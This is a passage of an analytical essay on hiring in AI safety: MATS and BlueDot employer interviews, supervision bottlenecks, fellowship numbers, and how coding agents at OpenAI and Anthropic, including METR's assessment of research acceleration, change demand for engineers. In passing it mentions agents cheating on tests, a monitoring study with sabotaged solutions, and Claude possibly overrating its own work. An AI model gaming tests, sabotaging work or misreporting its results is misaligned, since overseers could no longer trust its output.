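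The study also gives little information on how many suitable people were available. A small organisation may want an Iterator but be unable to afford one, which doesn't show that Iterators are scarce. The funders of independent researchers told MATS that they already had plenty of talented applicants and wanted more proposals within a few promising research directions. MATS took this as a sign that funders wanted independent researchers to work more like Iterators. Those funders were describing a mismatch between what applicants proposed and what funders wanted to support, which more engineers would not necessarily have solved.

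As a training programme, MATS also had its own reason to favour Iterators, who were comparatively easy to identify, train and place in jobs. That reason makes sense for a ten-week fellowship, which is too short to turn a beginner into a Connector, but it does not show that Iterators were scarce. Kidd told Haimes that MATS still considered mentorship the main bottleneck in AI safety, which is much closer to the claim about research leadership that MATS had set out to test than to any claim about engineers.

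Another reader objected to asking existing organisations how many Connectors they needed. The reader wrote that this was a bit like asking a company how many CEOs it wanted, because one that already has a CEO will say none, even if the world would benefit from ten more companies. A co-author replied that MATS had deliberately said little about what new organisations would need. The study described the jobs and grants on offer in early 2024, and the interviewees disagreed about how needs would change.

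This omission affects the conclusions about engineers too. Someone who starts an organisation of eight people might hire five or six Iterators, including some who had failed to get into existing organisations. Those organisations would then find good engineers harder to hire, but more engineers would be doing safety work. The report noted that Amplifiers could found organisations and so create jobs for the other two types. Kidd later argued in a post of his own that AI safety undervalues founders, and some readers answered that the field did not want more of them.

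## Demand moves to experienced people, late 2025 to spring 2026

MATS interviewed employers again in the last quarter of 2025 and found that their main shortage was of senior people who could supervise newcomers. John Teichman conducted all 23 interviews and wrote the report for MATS Research, which runs the fellowship. He spoke to hiring managers, team leads, founders and funders at labs, non-profits, safety companies, think tanks and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations using its own knowledge of the field, and fewer interviews were about governance than about technical work.

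Teichman warned that the study was not quantitative, and MATS, as in 2024, did not publish how many people gave each answer. Having one interviewer probably made the conversations easier to compare, but it also meant that one person decided which remarks mattered.

MATS trains newcomers, so it had little to gain from reporting that employers could not absorb the newcomers they already had, which makes this main finding more believable. It had more to gain from the related finding that employers depend on fellowships to observe candidates over several months, and it ended the report with a request for donations.

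### From scarce supervisors to selective hiring

Many talented junior researchers were applying, and some employers had the money to hire them. But a senior researcher can guide only a few juniors well, and growing too fast can overwhelm an organisation's senior researchers. Employers therefore preferred people who could work with little supervision from the start.

An invented example shows how strong this preference can become. Suppose a senior researcher can spare ten hours a week for supervision. A promising beginner needs five of those hours and finishes one study a year, while an experienced engineer needs one hour and finishes one and a half. The senior researcher can supervise either two beginners, who finish two studies a year between them, or ten experienced engineers, who finish 15, so an experienced engineer is worth 7.5 times as much as a beginner per hour of supervision. If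 money were the limit instead, the experienced engineer would be worth only 1.5 times as much.

An employer in this position has to know how much help a candidate will need, because a weak hire takes up hours that their senior supervisor would otherwise have given to someone else. Teichman attributed employers' reliance on trusted references to this shortage of supervisors.

Some of the larger organisations did have people who could supervise, but internal rules on headcount stopped them from hiring. A larger supply of engineers or senior researchers would not have helped them.

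Ryan Kidd of MATS linked the shortage to rapid growth in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast. He said that Anthropic's Alignment Science team was tripling in size each year and FAR.AI was doubling. Once an organisation reaches a certain size, he said, it mainly considers whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and whether they can soon manage others.

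The arithmetic supports him. A team of ten that triples each year hires 20 people in the first year and 60 in the second. If one supervisor can look after five newcomers, the team needs four supervisors in the first year and 12 in the second. Even if all ten original members supervise, at least two of the first year's recruits must also supervise within about a year of arriving, so the team can't hire only people who will need help for two years.

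Kidd said that some managers at OpenAI had 10 to 20 people reporting to them, and he believed that one manager on Anthropic's team had 18. A manager who meets each of 18 people for half an hour a week spends nine hours a week in those meetings. Such a team can grow without many managers, but only by hiring people who need little supervision. Hiring managers told Kidd that they had the money and a clear need, but that candidates were not good enough. Kidd had given Teichman guidance on the MATS report, so his account is not independent of it.

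### What the second round found about engineers

As in 2024, employers looking for technical researchers strongly preferred Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an established direction. Kidd also told listeners in January that Iterators were "still the main thing everyone wants to hire". But Iterators who needed a lot of help had become much less attractive to employers than those who did not.

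Teichman also found that frontier labs separate safety research from building its results into their products. Researchers test new ideas, while production engineers have to make an idea work in a commercial model without making it worse at anything else, such as following instructions, writing code or getting facts right.

A hypothetical model receives a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, and answers 20 of the harmful ones. A new safeguard cuts those 20 to five, but it also raises the share of ordinary requests wrongly refused from 1% to 4%, or from about 10,000 a day to about 40,000. In a research paper the safeguard might look like a success, since it stops three quarters of the harmful answers. The production engineer has to keep most of that benefit while getting rid of the 30,000 extra refusals. This job is hard to learn outside the lab because an outsider has neither the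 lab's requests nor its tests for everything else the model is supposed to do.

This work requires senior software engineering skills, which usually take years in industry to acquire. The labs filled these posts largely with their own engineers, who already knew the labs' internal systems. Fellows from outside had a better chance of getting a research post, especially if they specialised in an area such as evaluating language models.

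Internal hiring makes the demand for engineers harder to measure. A lab that moves five engineers from its product teams to safety work may never advertise a safety post, so the demand would not appear in a count of vacancies. The lab might then advertise five product jobs to replace them, which nobody would count as a safety shortage. But a lab that can fill a safety post by moving someone from another team is not very short of candidates for it. The finding shows that labs need senior engineers for safety work, but it is poor evidence that they can't get them.

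The largest change since 2024 was that most of the technical organisations now expected Connectors, who originate research directions, to become more valuable within two years as AI took over more of the daily experimental work. Few interviewees in the first round had shown much interest in hiring one. In advice to programmes like MATS, Teichman argued that training people to set research agendas might already do more good than training people to work on existing ones, but most employers were not yet hiring on that basis.

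Kidd, by contrast, predicted that Amplifiers, who are strongest at managing people and projects, would be the most wanted type within a year or two. Both predictions could come true, because an organisation may value one new Connector very highly and still need to hire several managers. Both are also forecasts, and employers had not yet made salary offers based on them.

A reader asked Teichman how well the 2024 report had held up, and worried that people might prepare for jobs as Connectors or Amplifiers that never appeared. He answered that MATS had not formally checked, but he thought the three types still described the field well. Labs still wanted Iterators, he said, but were starting to look for a mixture of Connector and Iterator, or at least for Iterators with exceptional research taste. He called the earlier findings "directionally correct, but subject to change" and suggested looking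 again in two years.

That answer is candid, but it is a weak test of the first report, which mostly described what employers wanted at the time. A proper check would have been to ask whether the organisations that wanted Amplifiers in early 2024 had hired them and then taken on more Iterators. MATS did not say how many employers took part in both rounds, so some of the apparent change may come from talking to different people.

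The leadership shortage had also changed slightly. In 2024, growing organisations had mainly wanted good people managers, but in 2025 employers lacked senior researchers who could both judge research and teach others to do it. The 2025 shortage is closer to the claim about research leadership that MATS set out to check in its first round.

### Engineers who can supervise themselves

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, reports a similar preference in an undated article, *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, but doesn't give MATS's explanation for it. BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers at organisations doing technical research, policy or communications. They most wanted people who could "own and lead work independently" and who cared about the risks of AI.

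BlueDot combined the answers into a profile for each kind of job. The engineer profile describes someone who has written good code in a demanding place, such as a large technology company or a fast-growing start-up. This person can make sound decisions about the design of databases, machine-learning systems and large programs, and can turn vague requirements into a working system even in an unfamiliar setting.

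Suppose a researcher asks for "something to check whether our agents are cheating on the tests". A beginner may need the researcher to define cheating, say which records to keep and decide how many false alarms are acceptable. BlueDot's engineer would look at some of the agents' work, propose a definition, build a rough version of the check and come back with two or three questions. The researcher would then spend half an hour on the request instead of half a day.

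The same profile includes knowing how to get a junior colleague past a difficult bug, so employers were asking engineers to provide some of the supervision the field lacked. This makes it harder to tell whether they were short of engineers or supervisors.

BlueDot warned that its profiles were composites, so no single employer may have wanted everything in them. The profiles also came from organisations with fewer than 50 staff, whose salaries could not compete with those of large technology companies. An employer that wants a proven engineer but pays less than a technology company will find few candidates, however many such engineers exist. BlueDot advised people with the right skills to take its own free course.

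Candidates could count as experienced without many years of work. BlueDot said that a few impressive projects could be enough, and that candidates did not need years in AI safety. The median MATS fellow was 27, according to Kidd, and about a fifth of fellows had no bachelor's degree. He thought exceptional programmers could always get a job in the field.

In late April 2026, someone new to the field reviewed the published evidence on hiring from roughly the previous three years. They reported a good supply of young technical researchers but a shortage of senior ones who could guide them. They described research managers as particularly hard to find and security specialists as also in demand, but did not single out research engineers.

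80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* gives two reasons why research managers are scarce. The job requires some familiarity with AI safety research as well as management experience and skill with people, and most people who care enough about AI safety to acquire that combination would rather do research themselves. But 80,000 Hours also thought project managers and executive coaches could do the job well without being great researchers. If so, employers could find many more candidates by asking for less technical experience.

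A research manager can take over some of a senior researcher's supervision. Suppose three seniors each have ten hours a week for supervision, and each junior needs two hours, one on research and one on plans, deadlines and problems with colleagues. The three can supervise 15 juniors. If a research manager with 30 hours a week takes over the second kind of help, the seniors can guide 30 juniors without working longer. In practice the two kinds of help are harder to separate, because a missed deadline is often caused by a flaw in the experiment.

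These sources agree partly because they draw on the same people. 80,000 Hours wrote its article after speaking to Kidd, although it said that other leaders had told it similar things. The April review relies heavily on Kidd and MATS for everything except grantmaking, as its author acknowledges. BlueDot's conversations are the most independent of the other sources, and they support the preference for independent workers better than the claim that a lack of supervisors caused it.

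### Two thousand fellows and their supervisors

The April review's figures show why applicants could struggle to find jobs even though employers were short of people. Many research fellowships accepted fewer than 3% of applicants, but together they still expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. The acceptance rates came from the reviewer's own unpublished research.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and 126 (5.7%) received offers. *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, written by another programme's organisers, estimates that programme's rate at about 3.5% and describes rates below 5% as very common.

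Low acceptance rates and large numbers of fellows can go together because people apply to several programmes. If every programme accepted 3% of applications, filling 2,000 places would take about 67,000 applications, and filling 2,500 would take about 83,000. If each person sent five applications, which is a guess, that would be roughly 13,000 to 17,000 people, of whom about 15% would get a place. A person's chance of getting in somewhere can therefore be much higher than the acceptance rate at any one programme, and a 3% rate doesn't mean that every fellow is in the top 3% of people who want to do this work.

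If all of these fellows found jobs in AI safety, they would need supervisors. A co-author of the 2024 MATS report estimated that one manager can supervise 5 to 10 people, and the low end seems reasonable for people in their first research job. At five juniors per senior, 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would need 400 to 500 seniors.

| Juniors per senior | Basis for the ratio | Seniors for 2,000 fellows | Seniors for 2,500 fellows |
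|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | MATS, about 120 fellows and 100 mentors | 1,667 | 2,083 |
| 5 | Low end of the 2024 estimate | 400 | 500 |
| 10 | High end of the 2024 estimate | 200 | 250 |
| 18 | The largest team that Kidd mentioned | 111 | 139 |

The MATS ratio is too low for this purpose because most mentors have another job and mentor only part-time. The ratio of 18 is too high because a manager with that many reports can't teach many of them. The calculation also assumes that everyone stays in the field. The April review says the share who stay is unlikely to be much above 80%, which would reduce the number of seniors from 400–500 to 320–400. Some fellows may also have completed two programmes in the year and been counted twice.

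Even the reduced number is large for such a small field. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* estimates that roughly 1,100 to a few thousand people worked on existential risks from AI. Between 29% and 36% of them would have had to supervise the new fellows if the total was 1,100, or 11% to 13% if it was 3,000. Many of these people were junior or did other kinds of work, and those who could supervise already had colleagues to look after. Another group of fellows would follow a year later. MATS was also moving to three fellowships a year in 2026 to train more people.

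Employers could not have hired all these people at once, so they had to turn many away or wait until the candidates needed less help. The figures fit MATS's explanation well but do not prove it, because the same number of fellows would have gone without jobs if employers had lacked the money or thought most of them too weak.

### Whether employers cause part of the shortage

Employers may also make the shortage worse by choosing badly or being too cautious. Ball (2025), in *Is EA still ‘talent-constrained’?*, reported applying for about 25 jobs connected with effective altruism. Each attracted hundreds of candidates, and one had more than 1,200. Ball doubted that searches lasting months found people enough better to be worthwhile, and suggested that employers fill most posts from a shortlist of people they already knew to be competent. Ball mostly had in mind jobs in areas such as communications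 and fundraising, where a decent candidate may be easier to recognise than in research engineering.

The April review made a similar criticism of fellowships. Even the best methods of assessing candidates predict job performance only moderately well, and programmes with thousands of applicants can spend little time on each. Many programmes also accepted fewer people than they had room for. If a lack of mentors were the only limit, they would have filled those places. Either the remaining applicants were too weak, or selectors could not tell which of them were strong.

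MATS seems to have run out of places before it ran out of applicants its mentors might take. Mentors ranked 189 such applicants, and MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. But MATS had already excluded most applicants before any mentor saw them. For its empirical track, it scored applicants 50% on research skills, 35% on technical skills and 15% on skills such as communication. Machine-learning engineering made up half of the technical part, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%, so the two kinds of engineering made up 28% of the total score.

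MATS also multiplied the research mark by 0.6 if an applicant's experience was distant from the work on offer. For example, an applicant with 60 out of 100 for research, 90 for technical skills and 80 for the rest would total 73.5 with directly relevant experience. With distant experience, such as engineering at a bank, the research mark would fall to 36 and the total to 61.5. The 12-point drop could easily decide the result, since about 60% of the empirical applicants who reached this stage went no further. The penalty may be sensible, because someone from a distant field probably needs more supervision, but it could also exclude engineers who would learn the field in a few months.

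One reply to Ball defended long searches, estimating that even a slightly worse hire could take up more than 60 hours a year of managers' and other staff's time, and sometimes far more if the employer had to start again. In a 2024 survey of people at effective altruism organisations, the typical respondent valued the best candidate for a junior post at $50,000 more than the second best, and the best candidate for a senior post at $225,000 more. Ball objected that only seven people had answered.

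Another reader doubted that hiring rounds could reliably identify the best candidate. Even the SAT, an American university admissions test with many carefully tested questions, can't reliably identify the best reader in a large group of good students, and a hiring process has fewer questions and more subjective marking. If an employer ran the same round five times and got three or four different winners, the winner of any one round would probably not be far ahead of the runner-up.

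Both sides can be right, depending on the numbers. Suppose a longer search takes 100 extra hours of staff time and the new employee stays three years. If hiring the worse candidate loses the employer 60 hours a year, avoiding that person saves 180 hours. The longer search is worth it only if it raises the chance of choosing the better candidate by at least 56 percentage points, which a few more interviews are unlikely to do. If the worse candidate loses the employer 300 hours a year, an improvement of 11 points is enough. Long searches therefore make most sense where a bad hire would do a lot of damage, and scarce supervision makes the damage greater. But interviews and work tests also take up the time of senior staff, who are already in short supply.

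Trusted references take much less time, but they leave out people nobody in the field knows. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) described six months of courses, events and unpaid projects by a web designer who still had no paid contract in the field. In the discussion that followed, Ben West, who was hiring for non-research roles, said that asking people he trusted for referrals worked well but meant that he did not hire from outside his circle. Another reader called this "musical chairs". The same objection applies to engineers, because when one organisation hires a trusted engineer from another, the vacancy moves and the field is still one engineer short. A fellowship can add someone new to the circle, because a mentor who has worked with a stranger for ten weeks can recommend them afterwards, but the mentoring takes up a senior researcher's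 time.

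## What coding agents do to the demand for engineers, 2025 to 2026

A coding agent is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code over many steps with little human help, so it can do part of a research engineer's job. Some people predict that employers will therefore need fewer engineers, while others expect the best engineers to become more valuable because someone still has to choose what the agents build and check whether it works.

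Both predictions can follow from the same arithmetic. Suppose a study takes an engineer 100 hours, 60 for coding and 40 for planning and interpreting the outputs. If an agent makes the coding five times faster, the study takes 12 + 40 = 52 hours, and the engineer can finish about 1.9 times as many studies. The other 40 hours are now about 77% of the job. Even if the agent wrote all the code instantly, the engineer could finish only 2.5 times as many studies.

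An employer with ten engineers and a fixed list of studies could now finish it with six. An employer with a long backlog would keep all ten, and each further hire would add nearly twice as many studies as before. The backlog case seems closer to what safety employers describe. Apollo said in 2023 that it had more projects than people, and the frontier labs told MATS in 2024 that they had large backlogs.

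The speed-up also changes which engineers are most productive. Suppose one engineer needs 40 hours for a study's coding and 60 for everything else, while a colleague needs 60 hours for the coding and 40 for the rest. Without an agent, each takes 100 hours. With an agent, the faster coder takes 68 hours and the colleague takes 52, so the colleague finishes about 30% more studies in the same time.

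### What the labs report about themselves

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and held 53 detailed interviews. The engineers could hand over at most 20% of their tasks completely to AI, mainly tedious ones (Shibu, 2025, *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI*). In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic said that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May. These figures are hard to compare because one counts tasks and the other counts code. An engineer who spends a day deciding what a program has to do and then asks Claude to write it may write none of the merged code and still do the hardest part of the work.

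Anthropic also reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of METR, estimated that if each line of the new code was as good and as concise as a line of the old, a researcher's output had more than doubled under every economic model he tried. This was his own opinion, and some of his colleagues disagreed.

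Under the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, eight times the code would produce less than eight times the research if everything else stayed the same. If coding has a weight of 60%, research output rises by a factor of 8^0.6, or about 3.5. If half of the new code is padding, the real increase in code is fourfold and research output rises by 4^0.6, or about 2.3. The result depends heavily on the quality of the code, which a count of merged code does not measure.

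By a broader measure that Anthropic published in September, Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. 80,000 Hours describes this as work that Claude does end to end under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so any tendency by Claude to overrate or underrate itself would affect the figure.

OpenAI had set itself the goal of building an automated research intern. In *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, published on 6 September 2026, it announced that it had built one, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. Help Net Security reported that month that OpenAI's agents had needed human intervention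 on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully.

In late 2025, employers told MATS that they were short of supervisors, not juniors, so an automated intern doesn't obviously address their shortage. It would help if it needed less of a senior engineer's time than a junior does for the same amount of work. If it needs as much, it makes junior-level work cheaper but doesn't ease the shortage.

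### Which parts of the job agents can do

OpenAI published more detailed figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). In October its agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that some of the improvement might come from researchers changing which tasks they give the agents, as Infobae noted in *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026).

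Success rates varied widely between tasks. The rates in the first two columns of the table come from Infobae and from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The last column is an invented example in which an engineer gives agents ten tasks that would each take three hours by hand. The engineer spends half an hour checking each result, then redoes every failed task from scratch.

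| Task | Completed by agents alone | Engineer's hours for ten tasks, instead of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Watching a training run | 79% | 11.3 |
| Answering a technical question | 72% | 13.4 |
| Starting a training run | 35% | 24.5 |
| Building environments to train or evaluate models | 29% | 26.3 |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% | 27.5 |

At a success rate of 79%, the engineer saves almost 19 of the 30 hours, but at 25% only two and a half. Real savings are probably larger, since a failed attempt often contains usable work, and a hint may be enough to fix it. But the example assumes that the engineer spots every failure in half an hour. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. An engineer who accepted all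 ten results on the last line of the table without checking them would save 30 hours but put seven or eight faulty programs into the study.

In the invented monitoring study, preparing 500 programming tasks with honest and sabotaged solutions is most like building an evaluation environment, which was one of the agents' weakest areas. METR and Apollo do a lot of this work, so they may have gained less from agents than a lab team that mostly monitors training runs. However, the rates come from OpenAI's own systems and the tasks its staff chose to hand over.

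In a small experiment, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished work for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering in both case studies, but the original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one study with GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, had a similar outcome.

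Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate. Even if authors would accept half of all such results, they would reject both of the first two a quarter of the time. The models were also already a little old by the autumn. The study is more useful as an example of the work that can remain once the engineering is done. It fits the view of OpenAI's researchers that their own agents still lacked research taste.

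OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two of its models came from. Those who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas for both models. According to Infobae, one researcher had no confidence that people would keep this advantage for long.

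### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of this shows how much faster a whole company works when its staff use agents. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October investigating that question. They examined scores for unreleased models, data on computing power, staff surveys and counts of code, and interviewed about 15 people. On 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

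METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main published evidence is an Anthropic index, reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, that combines scores from many benchmarks. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

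METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI. On the simplest reading, if the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8 and other causes added 0.2. The people METR interviewed said that AI mostly helped them with research and seldom made important contributions on its own. One described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Ethan Perez recommended a similar way of working in 2024, when people still had to write most of the code for each idea.

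Anthropic staff gave a much higher estimate of their own gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, roughly twice what they had reported with an earlier model a few months before, according to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026). METR gave these answers little weight because people had answered quickly and because one person's gain does not speed up the company by the same amount, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company for relying on a staff survey, citing the small sample and how the questions were framed.

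Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, cut most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduced, he said that publishing the details would have revealed commercial secrets and shown other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it hard to say exactly by how much.

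Some critics doubted METR's independence because it can work inside Anthropic only as long as Anthropic allows it. METR takes no money from the labs, but it disclosed that one of the report's co-authors had received a job offer from Anthropic during the project and turned it down. Mother Jones reported that METR had since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. The offer is a small sign that Anthropic still wanted to hire technical people when, by METR's estimate, AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's research.

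Toby Ord, a philosopher, questioned the size of the acceleration. Claude Mythos, one of the models on the chart, came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run tends to produce a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord estimated that progress since October 2025 was only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris answered that the scores were just the part of the evidence that Anthropic had left in, and not METR's main reason for its conclusion. Both points are fair. Ord's estimate lies within METR's range, and readers who prefer METR's central figure have to trust its judgment of evidence that few people have seen.

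Anthropic's earlier estimates were somewhat lower. In August it said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which was barely true, since METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* (2026), METR thought the August report as a whole understated the acceleration. A later Anthropic document gave a figure of 1.7. METR's 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released.

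OpenAI's figures suggest a smaller change there. iXBT reports that OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of an index by the research institute Epoch, a similar combination of benchmark scores. Epoch puts the general trend since late 2024 at 14 points a year. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, but the two periods overlap, so the comparison probably understates any acceleration. The two labs may have benefited from AI to different degrees, or Anthropic may partly have been catching up with its rivals. All these figures measure how fast companies improve their models on tasks that are easy to mark. Nobody has measured the pace of safety research in the same way, and much of that research tests whether such scores measure what they seem to measure.

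### Do agents multiply engineers or join them?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains in three steps why Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done if the company really is moving twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

A model's abilities depend on the computing power used to train it and the quality of the methods. Growth in computing power did not accelerate, so the methods must have improved more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Improving methods takes both people's work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the work alone speeds up progress by a factor of only about 1.4, the square root of two. Making methods improve two to three times as fast therefore takes the square of that, or four to nine times as much work. A company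 that moves faster also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so it needs still more work to keep up the pace. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is that the total is about ten times as much work.

This is close to the staff's own estimate of 12, but METR considered that estimate very weak evidence, so the agreement adds little. Cotra's figure also depends on METR being right about the doubling. She compares the effect to each researcher living ten days for every day that passes outside, and thinks Anthropic probably could not have gained as much by hiring any number of people.

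That comparison does not show how much one more engineer would add, which depends on how the work of agents and people combines. Suppose a lab's 100 researchers, using agents, do as much work as 1,000 could do without agents, and progress grows with the square root of the work, as in Cotra's second step. The lab then hires ten more people.

If agents multiply what each person can do, ten hires raise the lab's total labor from the equivalent of 1,000 people to 1,100, and progress rises by 4.9%. Ten hires would have produced the same percentage gain before the lab had agents, but the lab now moves faster, so 4.9% is a larger absolute gain. If the agents work largely on their own, they do as much as 900 people however many staff the lab has. Ten hires then raise the total only from 1,000 to 1,010, and progress rises by 0.5%.

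So the prediction that engineers will become more valuable fits agents that need a person to direct them, and the prediction that they will lose their jobs fits agents that don't. Anthropic staff gave METR accounts that support the first prediction for 2026. But Anthropic estimates that Claude led about a quarter of its research in August, up from almost none in February, which suggests that the prediction of job losses could become more accurate quite soon. METR also saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

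### Senior engineers, junior engineers and tests

When MATS interviewed employers in late 2025, some teams at frontier labs said their way of working had "completely changed" within three years. They were moving towards agents that build entire features by themselves. The interviewees said senior engineers used these tools far more effectively than juniors. A senior engineer notices when an agent has designed a program badly and tells it what to change. Juniors often accept what the agent produces and keep building on it, until the code is so tangled that someone has to rewrite it.

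In the example at the start of this section, an agent cut a study from 100 hours to 52. Suppose a senior engineer spends another five hours correcting the agent's design, for a total of 57. A junior engineer instead accepts the design and finishes in 52 hours, but a month later a senior colleague has to spend 40 hours rewriting the program. Together they spend 92 hours, only slightly less than the original 100. The junior saves 48 hours, but the rewrite takes 40 hours from a colleague whose time was already scarce.

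Employers told MATS that they expected to need fewer juniors for technical execution within two to five years. The labs also expected AI to replace most of an Iterator's skills within a few years, even though Iterators were still the people they most wanted to hire. Hiring them can still make sense, because an engineer who is useful from the first month can repay the cost of hiring within a year, whatever happens after that. A beginner who needs 18 months of practice may become good at running experiments just as agents take over that work.

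The interviews took place at about the time that, by METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic began to speed up, so the interviewees were describing earlier agents. Better agents might reduce the damage from a junior's lack of judgment by designing programs well, or increase it by producing much more code. OpenAI's findings a year later, when agents still needed close supervision, favour employers' view that judgment matters, but OpenAI didn't compare seniors with juniors.

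If employers do hire fewer juniors, they will eventually have fewer seniors. Anthropic's engineers were already worried about part of this in August 2025. They said they often took questions to Claude that they would once have taken to a colleague, which left fewer chances for mentoring, as Shibu reported. Some feared losing the ability to write and criticise code, and one thought it was harder to learn anything properly when Claude could produce the answer. Senior engineers who get fewer questions have more time this year, but asking those questions was also how juniors learned to notice a bad design, and employers want more people who can do that.

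Agents have also made it harder to tell which engineers are good. In January 2026 Anthropic described redesigning a take-home test for job candidates because its own models could pass the old one. The redesign suggests that it still wanted to hire people for the work.

In the earlier example of 100 applicants, a coding test left the employer with 13 or 14 people to try out. If an agent can pass the test, any of the 100 can pass by handing in the agent's work. The employer then has to try out nearly all of them or rely more on recommendations from people it knows. It could also allow agents and ask candidates to find a fault in a program that an agent has written. That would test the checking that now makes up more of the job, but only until agents could find the fault themselves.

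### Would a lab rather have an agent or an engineer?

The most direct evidence for the first prediction is an internal OpenAI poll in which 27 of 28 researchers said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a 2024 model and a mid-career engineer. However, a real new hire would also have the newest model. The poll shows that the researchers valued two years of AI progress more than an engineer's help, but not whether they would still want an engineer in addition to the newest model.

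In a survey, 101 research staff said what they would give up for three months to keep access to the best coding agents. According to iXBT, the median answer was at least 40% of their team or at least 30% of its computing power. If a team of 20 would give up eight people, it must believe that 12 people with agents can do at least as much as 20 without. By that estimate, agents make each person at least 1.7 times as productive, which is close to the 1.9 times in the example above and far below the 12 times that Anthropic's staff claimed.

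The two medians also suggest that losing 1% of their computing power would matter slightly more to these researchers than losing 1% of their colleagues. By contrast, Rohin Shah estimated in early 2025 that people mattered about ten times as much as computing power for his Google DeepMind team. Part of the difference must come from the questions, because OpenAI asked about large losses across all its research and Shah was writing about small gains for one team. But agents could also have contributed to the difference if they had made labor more plentiful and computing power for experiments had not kept up. METR found no sign that a lack of computing power for experiments would hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months, though it was not confident in that finding.

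Using agents as heavily as OpenAI does would be expensive for smaller employers. The median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges its customers, and the heaviest tenth used $23,000 or more. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, which is more than the highest salary METR offered for its research post in 2026. A non-profit that paid these prices and matched OpenAI's use would spend more on each engineer's agents than on the engineer. METR is partly protected because the AI companies whose models it tests let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering, as KSL reports. An organisation without such an arrangement might get more from hiring another engineer who used agents sparingly than from heavy agent use.

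OpenAI's demand for people to work on safety rose while coding agents improved. The staff work it recorded on safety and alignment grew by 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. TechRadar reports that OpenAI attributed this to both recruitment and existing staff moving from other work. New hires therefore account for only part of the increase, and some of them will have been scientists or managers.

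## Funded posts that stay open, summer and autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026 METR had about 35 staff and money to hire more, but could not hire them fast enough. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would like a team many times the size and that METR could raise the money for one, but that too few suitable people were available. METR was advertising salaries of up to $503,000. According to 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview, governments, companies and even religious groups had asked METR for help.

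Barnes had been less sure about funding in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, an undated appeal for donations. She wrote that METR's central constraint was adding "excellent new researchers and engineers", but that a lack of funds was part of the reason it could not recruit them, because AI companies were raising pay so quickly. The appeal probably came before the interview, because METR was still open to donations from individual lab employees, which it had stopped accepting by the summer of 2026.

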